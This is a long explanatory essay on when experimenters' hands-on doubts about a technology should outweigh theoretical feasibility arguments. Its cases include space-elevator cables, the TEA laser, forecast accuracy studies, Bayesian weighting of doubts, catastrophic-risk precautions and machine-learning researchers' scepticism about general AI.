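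Pugno objected that no cable would be perfect. He calculated that a hole with a radius of a quarter of a nanometre, roughly the space left by a few missing atoms, reduces a nanotube's strength to 59% of the ideal, and that larger holes reduce it to about a third. A cable 100,000 kilometres long would contain a million billion nanotube lengths end to end, so it would certainly include defective ones, and meteorites and corrosive oxygen in the upper atmosphere would cause more damage. He expected the finished cable to lose at least 70% of its theoretical strength.

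| Carbon nanotube material | Strength (gigapascals) | Taper ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect nanotube, calculated | about 100 | 1.9 |
| Best bundle of centimetre-long tubes, 2018 | just over 80 | 2.2 |
| Best single tube when Pugno wrote | 63 | 2.7 |
| Whole cable, Pugno's upper estimate | about 30 | 8 |
| Best spun fibre under sudden impact, 2024 | 14 | 90 |

The two later measurements, both from Chinese laboratories, partly support each side. Very small samples can be even stronger than Pugno's best example. But a fibre spun from many nanotubes, the nearest thing to a cable yet made, is much weaker than his estimate, and weaker still when pulled slowly, as a cable would be. Since a cable's mass grows roughly with its taper ratio, one made of this fibre would weigh almost 50 times as much as the ideal cable, even without a safety margin.

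Pugno worked mostly with models and simulations, so he was not an experimenter in the sense that Rutherford was. But he based his argument on tests in which people had pulled real nanotubes apart, and on long experience with other materials. No one has made a large glass cable as strong as a tiny glass whisker, for example. The elevator's designers had assumed that the cable would be as strong as a flawless specimen, which Drexler's rule of aiming only at lower bounds would have forbidden. Pugno said that the elevator would break if built as designed, but he left open whether a better design existed. Edwards's 15 years have passed, and nobody has yet made a suitable cable.

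### Clarke's first law

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed a rule for such disputes in 1962. He wrote that a distinguished but elderly scientist (over thirty, in physics) is almost certainly right when he calls something possible and very probably wrong when he calls it impossible.

Rutherford, who was 62, fits the law if he meant all atoms, but contradicts it if he meant only the ones he had split. Haroche, who was 51, fits it better, because he used the word "impossibility" and the experiments of 2024 and 2026 are strong evidence against him. The law doesn't cover Pugno, who rejected only a particular elevator design. It applies only to flat claims of impossibility, which is a weakness, because the doubts that matter most to someone deciding whether to pay for a project are about routes, dates and costs.

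The second half of Clarke's law is also almost impossible to refute, because someone may always succeed later, except when the claim of impossibility rests on a well-tested law of nature. Scientists of all ages, for example, have correctly said for centuries that perpetual-motion machines are impossible. Clarke's law also refers to the speaker's age and fame but leaves out what he has tried, which was the most informative thing about both Rutherford and Haroche.

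### Why lists of mistaken experts mislead

Writers who want to show that experts are too negative usually cite Rutherford, along with Lord Kelvin on flying machines and Admiral Leahy on the atomic bomb. Each example may be accurate, but together these examples are very weak evidence of how often experts are wrong, because a doubt becomes famous only when somebody does the thing that was doubted. Few readers will ever come across the name of someone like Pugno, who doubted a machine that has never been built.

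This effect can be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose experimenters express 1,000 doubts, of which 900 are correct and 100 are mistaken. If people remember half of the mistaken doubts but only one in a hundred of the correct ones, they remember 50 mistaken doubts and 9 correct ones. The experimenters were right 90% of the time, but they were wrong in about 85% of the cases people remember.

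Theorists' successes are also remembered selectively. Tsiolkovsky is famous because rockets flew, and Szilard's scheme for a chain reaction in beryllium would have been forgotten if chain reactions had not turned out to work in uranium.

A fair sample would have to start with doubts recorded before the outcome was known, whether or not they later became famous. These could come from referees' reports on one year's grant applications, or from every letter of objection in one journal. The sample would need the exact wording of each doubt, to distinguish a doubt about "these atoms" from a doubt about all atoms, and a note of what the doubter had tried. It would also need theorists' claims from the same period, since one side's error rate means little without the other's.

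The scoring date also matters. A judge would have scored Haroche and Raimond as right in 2010 but would score them as wrong on the main point today. The compiler should therefore fix the date in advance and keep a separate column for open questions. Abandoned projects are harder to score. If a committee believes the doubters and cancels the work, nobody builds the machine, and the doubt looks correct whether or not it was. The only remedy is to look for cases where another laboratory or country went ahead anyway.

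## What do experimenters know that theorists do not?

Experimenters know things they have never written down, including some they couldn't put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in the 1960s that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist, for example, keeps her balance without being able to state the rule she follows. A theorist who works from published results misses whatever experimenters left out of their papers, and can't easily find out how much that was.

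### The laser that nobody could copy from a paper

The sociologist Harry Collins found a good example in 1970, when he was a master's student and met a research group trying to copy a new type of laser, according to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). This laser, called the TEA laser, uses carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. Many laboratories had tried to get more power by raising the pressure, but electricity tends to jump through dense gas as a spark instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory found that a pulse sent across the tube could end before a spark formed, and it announced the laser in early 1970. The equipment was fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

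For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser, and at five in North America that had helped to pass on the technique. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser himself failed.

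Even the builders often did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on the equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very exact. A British group found the machining impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British group had filed the electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Part of the builders' skill was therefore knowing what they could safely ignore, which a theorist could not have guessed from the equations.

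Secrecy explains some of the failures. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always shows that its authors succeeded but never enables anyone else to repeat the work. Collins also concedes that the case suited his argument unusually well because the field was new and much of the skill was visible in the apparatus.

He later found a second case, in which physicists in Moscow had measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) recounts that laboratories in the United States and Britain could not reproduce the results, and that the disagreement led to mistrust. No one repeated the measurements successfully for about twenty years. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) stresses the importance of personal contact between the scientists.

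The sapphire case also shows how tacit knowledge can make an experimenter's doubt misleading. Western physicists had tried the measurement and failed, which would normally be a strong reason to doubt that it was feasible, but it was possible and they lacked the knack. Similarly, the Canadians built their laser despite written and spoken assurances that it could not work. A skilled laboratory's failure is good evidence about the method it tried, but weaker evidence about what a laboratory with different skills could do.

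### People who can do it and people who can discuss it

Collins and Robert Evans developed this into a distinction between contributory and interactional experts in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). Contributory experts can do the work. Interactional experts can't, but they have spent so long talking with those who do that they can discuss it as well as an insider. Collins became an interactional expert by spending decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. In 2006 Nature reported a test in which he and a physicist answered the same questions about the field. Nine specialists compared the answers without knowing who had written them. Seven could not tell which came from the physicist, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

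An interactional expert can therefore be a good judge of an argument about feasibility. A theorist who has spent years talking with experimenters deserves more trust about a laboratory step than one who has only read their papers. But the test also shows that an audience can easily mistake fluency for experience, so it has to ask what a speaker has tried in order to know which kind of expert they are.

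### The certainty trough

Collins also noticed that a scientific result seems more certain to people further from the work, which he summed up as "distance lends enchantment". The people who produced the result remember the bad runs and the judgements they had to make. They leave most of these out of the paper, and textbooks and television programmes leave out more.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, found that the engineers who produced a missile's accuracy figures knew how uncertain those figures were. Officials who were committed to the missile but hadn't produced the figures had the fewest doubts. Doubt rose again among people further from the work who disliked the whole programme or preferred a rival technology. Senator Barry Goldwater, for instance, had long distrusted missiles and attacked their supposed accuracy when he ran for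 president in 1964. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) named this pattern after the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work.

The support for this pattern comes mainly from interviews and case histories. MacKenzie says that several pieces of research suggest it, but he sketched his curve rather than plotting it from measurements. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen's fieldwork among American climate scientists provides evidence against it. She reported in 2005 that people who built climate models sometimes lost sight of the models' weaknesses, while meteorologists trained on observations were more critical. Working closely with a simulation may not have the same effect as working closely with an experiment, because an experiment can fail in ways that nobody programmed into it.

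A theorist who builds a design on a published result tends to doubt it less than the experimenters who produced it, a pattern known as the certainty trough. Phoenix was in this position when he overstated the experimental support for Freitas's diamond handle.

But the trough is also a reason to discount an experimenter's general unease. One laser builder told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the device worked, yet his lasers worked. If successful projects look this confused from close up, an experimenter who says that everything is harder than outsiders think gives little reason to expect failure. A doubt about a particular step is more informative, because experimenters don't have the same doubt about every project.

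### When to trust an expert's intuition

Sometimes an experimenter feels that something will not work but cannot explain why. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied fire commanders whose intuition was often right. When they published a joint paper on the subject in 2009, they found that they mostly agreed.

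Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, treat skilled intuition as recognition: something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern learned earlier. They therefore set two conditions for trusting it:

1. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable clues to what will happen.
2. The expert must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn those clues.

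Neonatal intensive care nurses meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. People who forecast political events many years ahead don't meet the first condition, and in Philip Tetlock's long study the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because false intuitions feel much like true ones. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* reports a consensus among researchers that this kind of expertise develops only under conditions that can be specified.

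The same person may meet the conditions for one task but not another, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". For example, weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail, and auditors may be good at checking accounts but poor at spotting fraud.

An experimenter's intuition is more reliable about steps they try every day than about what will be possible in thirty years. Atoms behave regularly, and someone who tries a step ten times a day gets more than 2,000 results a year. Their feeling that a tip is about to fail, or that a reaction will give the wrong product, deserves a good deal of trust even if they can't explain it. They have no such practice at judging whether anybody will manage the step within thirty years. In a forty-year career, they can see the result of a thirty-year forecast only if they make it in the first ten years. The outcome also depends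 on budgets and on inventions in other fields, which are much less regular than atoms.

Of the four levels of claim, practised intuition is most reliable about whether a key step works with present methods. It helps somewhat with the next few steps of a route, but very little with a distant date. These conditions apply only to intuition. If an experimenter can explain why a route will fail, other people can check the explanation, and it may be right even if the experimenter has little practice.

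### The planning fallacy

People who do the work also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, a bias that Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. Buehler, Griffin and Ross measured it in 1994 by asking 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Their average estimate for how long they would need if everything went as badly as it possibly could was only 49 days.

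Kahneman saw the same thing while writing a school textbook with a team in Israel. Everyone on the team expected to finish in about two years. He then asked one member, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. The expert, who had just given the same estimate as the others, thought that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The book took eight years. The expert had the relevant facts but had not thought to apply them to his own team, because he was imagining the steps of the plan.

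Practitioners' forecasts for their own projects should therefore be adjusted towards the record of similar projects, as fusion's missed forecasts suggest. Experimenters who doubt their own projects do so despite this optimism and their wish for funding. Moriarty's thirty-year forecast deserves more weight because it concerned work he wanted to do himself. An experimenter has neither of these reasons to favour a competitor's project, and may have a motive to exaggerate its problems.

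### How accurate are long-range forecasts?

Several researchers have gone back to old technology forecasts and scored them. Their results look wildly different:

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright, 2002 | 100 made in 1967 for the rest of the century | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% overall, about 80% for computers and communication |
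| Fye and colleagues, 2013 | Dated forecasts, excluding those more than 20 years ahead | The event happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Kott and Perconti, 2018 | 81 made in the 1990s for 2020 | Raters judged that a working system existed, with partial credit | Average score of 76% |

*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright 2002) uses a list of one hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener thought "very likely" by 2000. More than half did not arrive by then. Open Philanthropy notes that Kahn had been a nuclear strategist before he turned to forecasting the future more broadly. He was therefore an outsider to most of the technologies on the list, and his record is weak evidence of how well specialists forecast.

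*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) took 81 statements from five sources, including a news magazine and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army rated the statements in their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). A statement could score 1 only if its technology existed somewhere in the world as a tested system, a product on sale or equipment in at least experimental use.

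Much of the gap between 14% and 76% may come from the scoring. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored forecasts on whether they had the date right. The event had to happen within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. Suppose someone in 1996 predicted a device for 2020, 24 years ahead. Under Fye's rule, the device would have to appear between about 2013 and 2027. If it appeared in 2005, the forecast would be correct under Kott and Perconti's scoring but wrong under Fye's. If it appeared in 2025, the results would be reversed.

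The 76% figure probably overstates the forecasters' skill in another way, because some of the forecasts were easy. One from 1996 was that a cruise missile would be stealthy, but the US Air Force had received a stealthy nuclear-armed one several years earlier. Kott and Perconti did not compare their forecasters with a simple rule, such as assuming that weapons already in development would be finished. They also left out statements too vague to judge and technologies that nobody had predicted. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists vague wording and the lack of a baseline among its reasons for concluding that little of value can be learned from old forecasts.

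How strictly predictions are graded can matter even more. Peter Diamandis, a business associate of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, counted 127 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions (86%) as right or essentially right. If only predictions that came true as written and on time are counted, the list he relied on scores 4 out of 59.

In all three studies in the table, forecasts about computers did better than most others. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 87% for technologies that gather or process information and 65% for weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright suggests that steady trends in the cost and power of computers, already visible in 1967, made computers easier to predict. Assemblers, fusion plants and space elevators have had no such trend in cost, so the lower figures are the better guide to forecasts about them.

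None of the three shows whether experimenters forecast better than theorists. The nearest result comes from Fye and colleagues, who compared forecasting methods. Forecasts from experts had the most events that eventually happened, while statistical methods predicted the timing better. That fits with trusting specialists more about whether something can be done than about when, though the experts may simply have chosen likelier events. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. This doesn't contradict the planning fallacy, which concerns people's own projects, but it is a reason not to assume that every technology forecast is too optimistic.

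Individual successes by insiders are no better as evidence. Bill Gates, who knew the software industry in detail, foresaw a great deal about the web in his 1995 memo "The Internet Tidal Wave", but people still read the memo because he was right. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, who then ran the same company and had the same kind of access, said that the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

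There is even less evidence about doubts, since nearly all the forecasts in these studies were that something would happen. Kott and Perconti's list includes two doubts from the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, who wrote that neither laser weapons nor electromagnetic guns would be available on ground vehicles or aircraft by 2020. The thriller on the same list had an electromagnetic gun firing from an aircraft. O'Hanlon was right about the guns, but he had studied the science as an analyst, and nobody has scored a comparable set of doubts from the people who were trying to build them.

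## When should a hands-on doubt outweigh a theoretical argument?

Since nobody has scored a fair sample of doubts, the conditions for trusting one have to come from individual cases and from reasons why those cases turned out as they did. An experimenter's doubt should weigh most when:

1. it names a step that the theorist's argument needs;
2. someone has tried that step, or a close relative of it;
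3. someone has measured the obstacle, and better tools would not remove it;
4. nature offers no working example;
5. the other known routes face the same obstacle.

Smalley's argument about fingers fails the first condition, because Drexler's machine did not need to grip every atom separately. But Moriarty objected to a handle that Freitas had proposed and to a tool from *Nanosystems*, so if he was right, the advocates had to change their plans.

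Whether an earlier attempt is similar enough to count against a new proposal depends on what went wrong. Rutherford's laboratory had fired protons, which nuclei repel, but nuclei don't repel neutrons. Haroche and Raimond had watched quantum states decay but had never tried to correct the errors. Even a laboratory that has tried the exact step may have lacked the necessary skill, as Western physicists did with sapphire, so failures by several differently trained groups are stronger evidence than a failure by one.

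Pugno's doubt about the space elevator meets the third condition fairly well, because better factories would reduce the defects in such a long cable but not eliminate them. But a doubt in 1903 about filling rockets with liquid hydrogen would have reflected only the equipment of the time, though it would still have been a good reason to reject an early date for such rockets.

A natural example is strong evidence that something is possible, but only for what nature does. Ribosomes build proteins, not diamond, and the sun sustains fusion without a reactor wall that could wear out. The lack of a natural example is much weaker evidence of impossibility, since telephones work and nature has none. The absence matters mainly because it leaves the theorist without a quick answer to the doubt.

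The engineers' worry about reactor walls applies to both tokamaks and laser plants because deuterium-tritium fuel releases fast neutrons in each, so switching from one design to the other doesn't remove the problem.

Even a mathematical proof may rule out less than it seems to. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, examines proofs of impossibility in physics. In 1967 the physicists Coleman and Mandula proved that symmetries of space and time could not combine with symmetries of particles' internal properties, such as charge, except in a trivial way that leaves the two independent. Most work on the question stopped. Within seven years, three groups had combined them using a more general kind of algebra than the proof assumed. None was trying to get round the theorem, and their first papers didn't mention it. Dardashti concludes that such theorems are at first "unreliable tools in stopping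 research programmes". Most of the paper's examples are theorems that physicists later got round, so they don't show how often this happens. They do suggest that it is worth checking even the assumptions that seem too ordinary to list.

### When theory should prevail

The theorist should prevail when the calculation uses accepted laws, leaves a wide margin for error and is applied only to what it covers, and when the experimenter's doubt is about a different machine, an untried step or the limits of present equipment. Theory is therefore strongest at level one, where the question is only whether known laws allow the proposed result. A sound calculation can also resolve a doubt directly, as the threshold theorem did for part of Haroche and Raimond's.

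A working example in nature or a way round the obstacle should also favour the theorist, even if the doubt meets every other condition, so it would be a mistake to count how many conditions a doubt meets. For example, the neutron provided a way round the obstacle, which was enough to defeat the broad version of Rutherford's doubt.

The conditions come from the same cases that they explain, so the fact that they fit those cases is no test of them.

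### How far should a doubt move the odds?

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, gives a way to weigh a doubt. It compares how often experimenters would voice the doubt if the technology were going to work with how often they would voice it if the technology were going to fail:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the doubt if it works ÷ chance of the doubt if it fails)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone starts from even odds and hears one of two doubts:

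| Doubt (illustrative figures) | Voiced if it works | Voiced if it fails | Chance that it works, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General: "this is harder than you think" | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| Specific and tested | 10% | 60% | 14% |

The general doubt multiplies the odds by 60/90, which lowers the chance of success to 40%. The drop is small because experimenters often voice this doubt about successful projects too. The specific doubt multiplies the odds by 10/60, which lowers the chance to one in seven. If the technology is going to work, the step must be possible, so careful attempts should seldom meet an obstacle that looks permanent. Even when a project is going to fail, the specific doubt is less common than the general one, because nobody may have reached the step that will stop it yet.

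The starting point matters too. Someone who was already 90% confident because of a strong calculation would still be 60% confident after hearing the specific doubt. If experimenters have tried the critical steps and none of them reports such an obstacle, the same figures raise an even chance to 69%, but the lack of reports means much less if no one has tried those steps yet.

### Ten sceptics with one reason

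Suppose ten experimenters all voice the general doubt. If each reached it independently, the odds of success would shrink by a third ten times, and the chance of success would fall from 50% to 1.7%. If nine of them are repeating the tenth, the chance should fall only to 40%, as it would with one experimenter's doubt.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) uses Bayes' rule to show that a second sceptic who agrees with the first adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree when the first is right than when he is wrong. A follower who believes everything a guru says would agree either way, so his agreement adds nothing. The same is true of a follower who agrees 80% of the time whether the guru is right or wrong.

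People who agree can provide no more evidence than one person would, even if they have never met. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut and one person who goes by its head movements. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. If the millions judge a chicken to be male and the one judges it to be female, the two sexes are still about equally likely, because the millions have all applied the same method to the same bird. Barnett's test is whether an outsider could have predicted their agreement in advance. By that test, ten laboratories that fail with the same kind of microscope tip may provide little more evidence than one, and an eleventh with a different instrument would add much more.

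Real experts usually share only some of their information. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated the combined value of overlapping estimates and found that the upper limits "tend to be remarkably low". For example, if all the estimates are equally good and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5, ten of them are worth about 1.8 independent estimates, and adding more can never raise that above two.

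Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's rule is not true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Lackey points out that a person who checks a source's reliability before copying its answer does add evidence. Barnett replies that the new evidence is the favourable check rather than the copied answer. The two views differ little about a case like Smalley's. A chemist who read his article, looked for mistakes and found none added some evidence, while one who only repeated his conclusion added almost none. Once Drexler had answered the argument about fingers, every chemist who had relied on it lost the same support.

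Varied skills also help. *Value of independence between experts* argues that groups with a wider range of critical viewpoints are less likely to wrongly accept a hypothesis. A plasma physicist, a metallurgist and a tritium specialist could each catch mistakes that the others would miss, so if all three thought a fusion plant would work, their agreement would be stronger evidence than that of three plasma physicists.

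### Chains and alternative routes

Most routes to a new technology consist of steps that all have to work. If there are five steps and each has a 90% chance of working, given that the earlier ones have worked, the whole route has a 59% chance. If an experimenter's doubt lowers one step's chance to 20%, the route's chance falls to 13%, even if the theorist has a good case for the other four.

The theorist's best reply is usually to propose another route. Three independent routes with a 13% chance each give a 34% chance that at least one works. A single route that avoids the weak step has a 59% chance if its other steps are as likely to work as before. Proposing another route is easier to defend than insisting that the weak step will work, because the theorist can accept the experimenter's evidence. For instance, Moriarty could be right about the diamond handle while CBN placed carbon atoms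 without one.

Extra routes help much less when they share the doubtful step. If all three routes depend on the same step, which has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one route works is only 19%, and adding more routes can't raise it above 20%. Routes may also share a budget, a supplier or an unstated assumption. For example, three designs for a fusion plant may all depend on the same supply of tritium.

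Both kinds of calculation are easy to abuse. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* cites Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance at 75%.

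Arbital lists several mistakes that produce such results. People forget to raise the chances of later stages to reflect success in the earlier ones. A laboratory that has solved four hard problems, for example, has probably acquired money and skills that will help with the fifth. People also overlook ways to skip a stage, and someone who wants a low answer can always list more stages. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the page quotes, recommends never reasoning this way. His advice is a fair warning about chains of guesses, but it goes too far when someone has measured the steps, as CBN did.

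Theorists can make the opposite mistake, described in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, of listing many routes and slightly overestimating the chance that each will work. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 18%. Guessing 5% for each gives an estimate of 40%. A theorist who says only that there must be many ways to do it may be making this mistake without stating any numbers, and should have to describe at least one way in detail.

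### How can a layperson judge rival experts?

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use:

- the arguments that each expert gives;
- how many other experts agree;
- what third parties, including those who award credentials, think of each expert's competence;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

A layperson can't check most technical arguments but can see which of them get an answer. A reader who knew no chemistry could have noticed in 2003 that Drexler had replied to Smalley's "fat fingers" argument but had not shown that enough reactions would work reliably. Goldman warns that the speed and polish of a reply are much weaker evidence, because debaters can learn both.

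Yudkowsky (2007) argues in *Argument Screens Off Authority* that a speaker's standing should matter little if the listener fully understands the argument. He allows two exceptions. An experienced person is more likely to know of evidence on the other side, and judging a step in an argument may require intuitions that take decades to acquire. Both exceptions favour experimenters when the dispute is about laboratory work. A reader commenting on the essay adds that audiences often think they understand technical arguments when they don't, which helps popular cranks win debates.

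Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the best evidence. An ordinary person can't now check a prediction that Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can. Predictions about technology that give a date can be checked in the same way. But the wait is long, and few experts have made enough of these predictions for their track records to mean much.

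Incentives are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen better drugs to study, which would explain part of the gap. But a favourable conclusion is still weaker evidence when a drug company funded the study.

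Bayes' rule gives the size of the discount. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a rival for the same grant would voice the general doubt 85% of the time if the project were going to work and 95% of the time if it were not. The doubt then lowers a 50% chance of success to 47%, whereas the same words from a disinterested experimenter would lower it to 40%. A company founder's optimism should be discounted in the same way, while a statement against the speaker's own interest, such as Moriarty's thirty-year forecast, deserves extra weight. The discount applies to claims that people ask others to take on trust, so a rival's published measurements need no discount if others can repeat them.

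Consulting more members of a field won't correct for an incentive they all share. Goldman notes that researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders. This could make experimenters too hopeful about their own field and too harsh about another.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that such tests will not reliably lead a layperson to a better justified judgement. That is a serious objection if the layperson has to decide which expert is right about the chemistry. It is weaker if the layperson only asks whether the doubter has named a step and whether anyone has tried it, because the two sides often agree on the answers. In 2005, for example, an advocate of assemblers could have accepted that nobody had yet made the ethynyl tool work while rejecting all of Moriarty's conclusions from it.

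### Believing a doubt and acting on it

Even when a doubt settles how likely a technology is to work, the right decision may also depend on what is at stake. Suppose the specific doubt has lowered the chance to 14%. An investor who would have to spend $100 million for a total return of $300 million needs a chance of at least 33% to break even, and should decline. But suppose the technology, if it worked, would also cause $1 billion of damage, and a $10 million precaution would prevent half of it. The precaution is worth its cost at any chance above 2%, so someone who believes the doubt should still pay for it.

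*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) states the general principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The paper is about dangers from AI but takes an example from the space shuttle *Challenger*. The evening before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that the cold could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle exploded, killing its crew of seven. NASA's management aimed for a risk of disaster of one in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put the actual risk at about one in 100. Even on the engineers' estimate, a launch would nearly always succeed, but the risk was a thousand times the managers' target.

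Experimenters' doubt that a dangerous technology will work has to meet a higher standard than the experimenters' doubt at Thiokol, because it is a reason to relax rather than a reason for caution. Price compares this with a criminal trial, where the prosecution bears the heavier burden of proof because convicting an innocent person is so harmful.

An expert who calls a disaster impossible may also have made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety calculation gives only the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. With X for the disaster and A for a sound argument, the full chance is:

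P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the disaster happens. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Experts do make such mistakes. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

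The chance of a flaw is hard to estimate. A safety argument for an American particle collider needed around 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that even a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of a flaw in the argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests a one in 10 or one in 100 chance of a flaw in the Large Hadron Collider's safety assessment, based partly on the rate of statistical errors in leading journals. Those estimates are probably too high, because most of the journal errors are rounding or copying mistakes that need not change a conclusion. A second, independent argument reduces the risk, since both would have to fail.

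One objection is that this reasoning could justify worrying about anything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, and a stranger could demand any precaution by describing a large enough disaster. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to cause a catastrophe, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. Price accepts that tiny probabilities are a problem in general and would rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern. He adds that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. That reply works only if those probabilities are trustworthy, which is often disputed.

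The pencil reply is stronger because it requires anyone who raises a danger to describe how it would happen. Experimenters can then test the steps, and their results still affect how much to spend. At a 14% chance, halving a billion-dollar loss is worth about $70 million. If further failed attempts lowered the chance to 1.4%, it would be worth only $7 million, less than the $10 million cost of the precaution.

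## Have machine-learning researchers' doubts about general AI held up?

Machine-learning researchers have publicly doubted general AI for years, and some of their doubts were specific enough to check against later events. It is less clear which of these researchers count as experimenters. If the question is whether larger models of the present kind will keep gaining abilities, the only experimenters are the people who train the largest models, and nearly all of them work for companies. AAAI (2025), a report by the main scientific society for AI, acknowledges that the scale and cost of the leading models keep universities from developing them.

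Academics can test released models and train smaller ones. They often find real weaknesses this way, but they can't tell whether a larger model will have them too. Engineers who use the products know whether the output is good enough for their own work, but they know little about the next model. Company researchers have the most relevant experience, but they also benefit more than the other groups from being optimistic.

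### Four well-known sceptics

Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research laboratory, calls language models "an off-ramp" on the road to human-level AI. One of his arguments, from a podcast interview in January 2022, is that text leaves out things everyone knows, such as that pushing a table also moves the objects on it. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it.

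His other argument is that errors accumulate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The same formula gives the chance that a long run of carbon placements succeeds. With an error chance of one in 1,000, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct only about 37% of the time. LeCun concluded that AI needs a different design that learns to predict how the physical world changes and uses those predictions to plan.

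Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that neural networks can reason reliably. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that they suit tasks where rough results are good enough, but not tasks where a rare mistake is costly. He expects progress to come from hybrids that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Later that year he listed five things AI would not do by 2029:

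- follow a film and say accurately what is going on;
- answer questions about a novel reliably;
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
- turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because enough training data can produce skill at almost anything. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new tasks instead, and published a set of puzzles called ARC to do so. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Chollet thought language models mostly reapply patterns from their training, so they would do badly on puzzles unlike any they had seen.

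Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that impressive demonstrations will soon become useful products. He argues that when people see a machine do one thing well, they wrongly assume it has the general competence of a person who could do the same. In January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he has scored every year since. He did not expect dexterous robot hands to be generally available before 2030, or a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog before 2048. According to Inside Telecom's *We're Taking the Wrong Road to Human-Like AI, Experts Say*, Brooks chaired the part of the AAAI report that compares perceptions of AI with reality.

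Brooks experiments with robots, LeCun and Chollet have built neural networks, and Marcus has mostly tested other people's systems. None of the four became known for training the largest language models.

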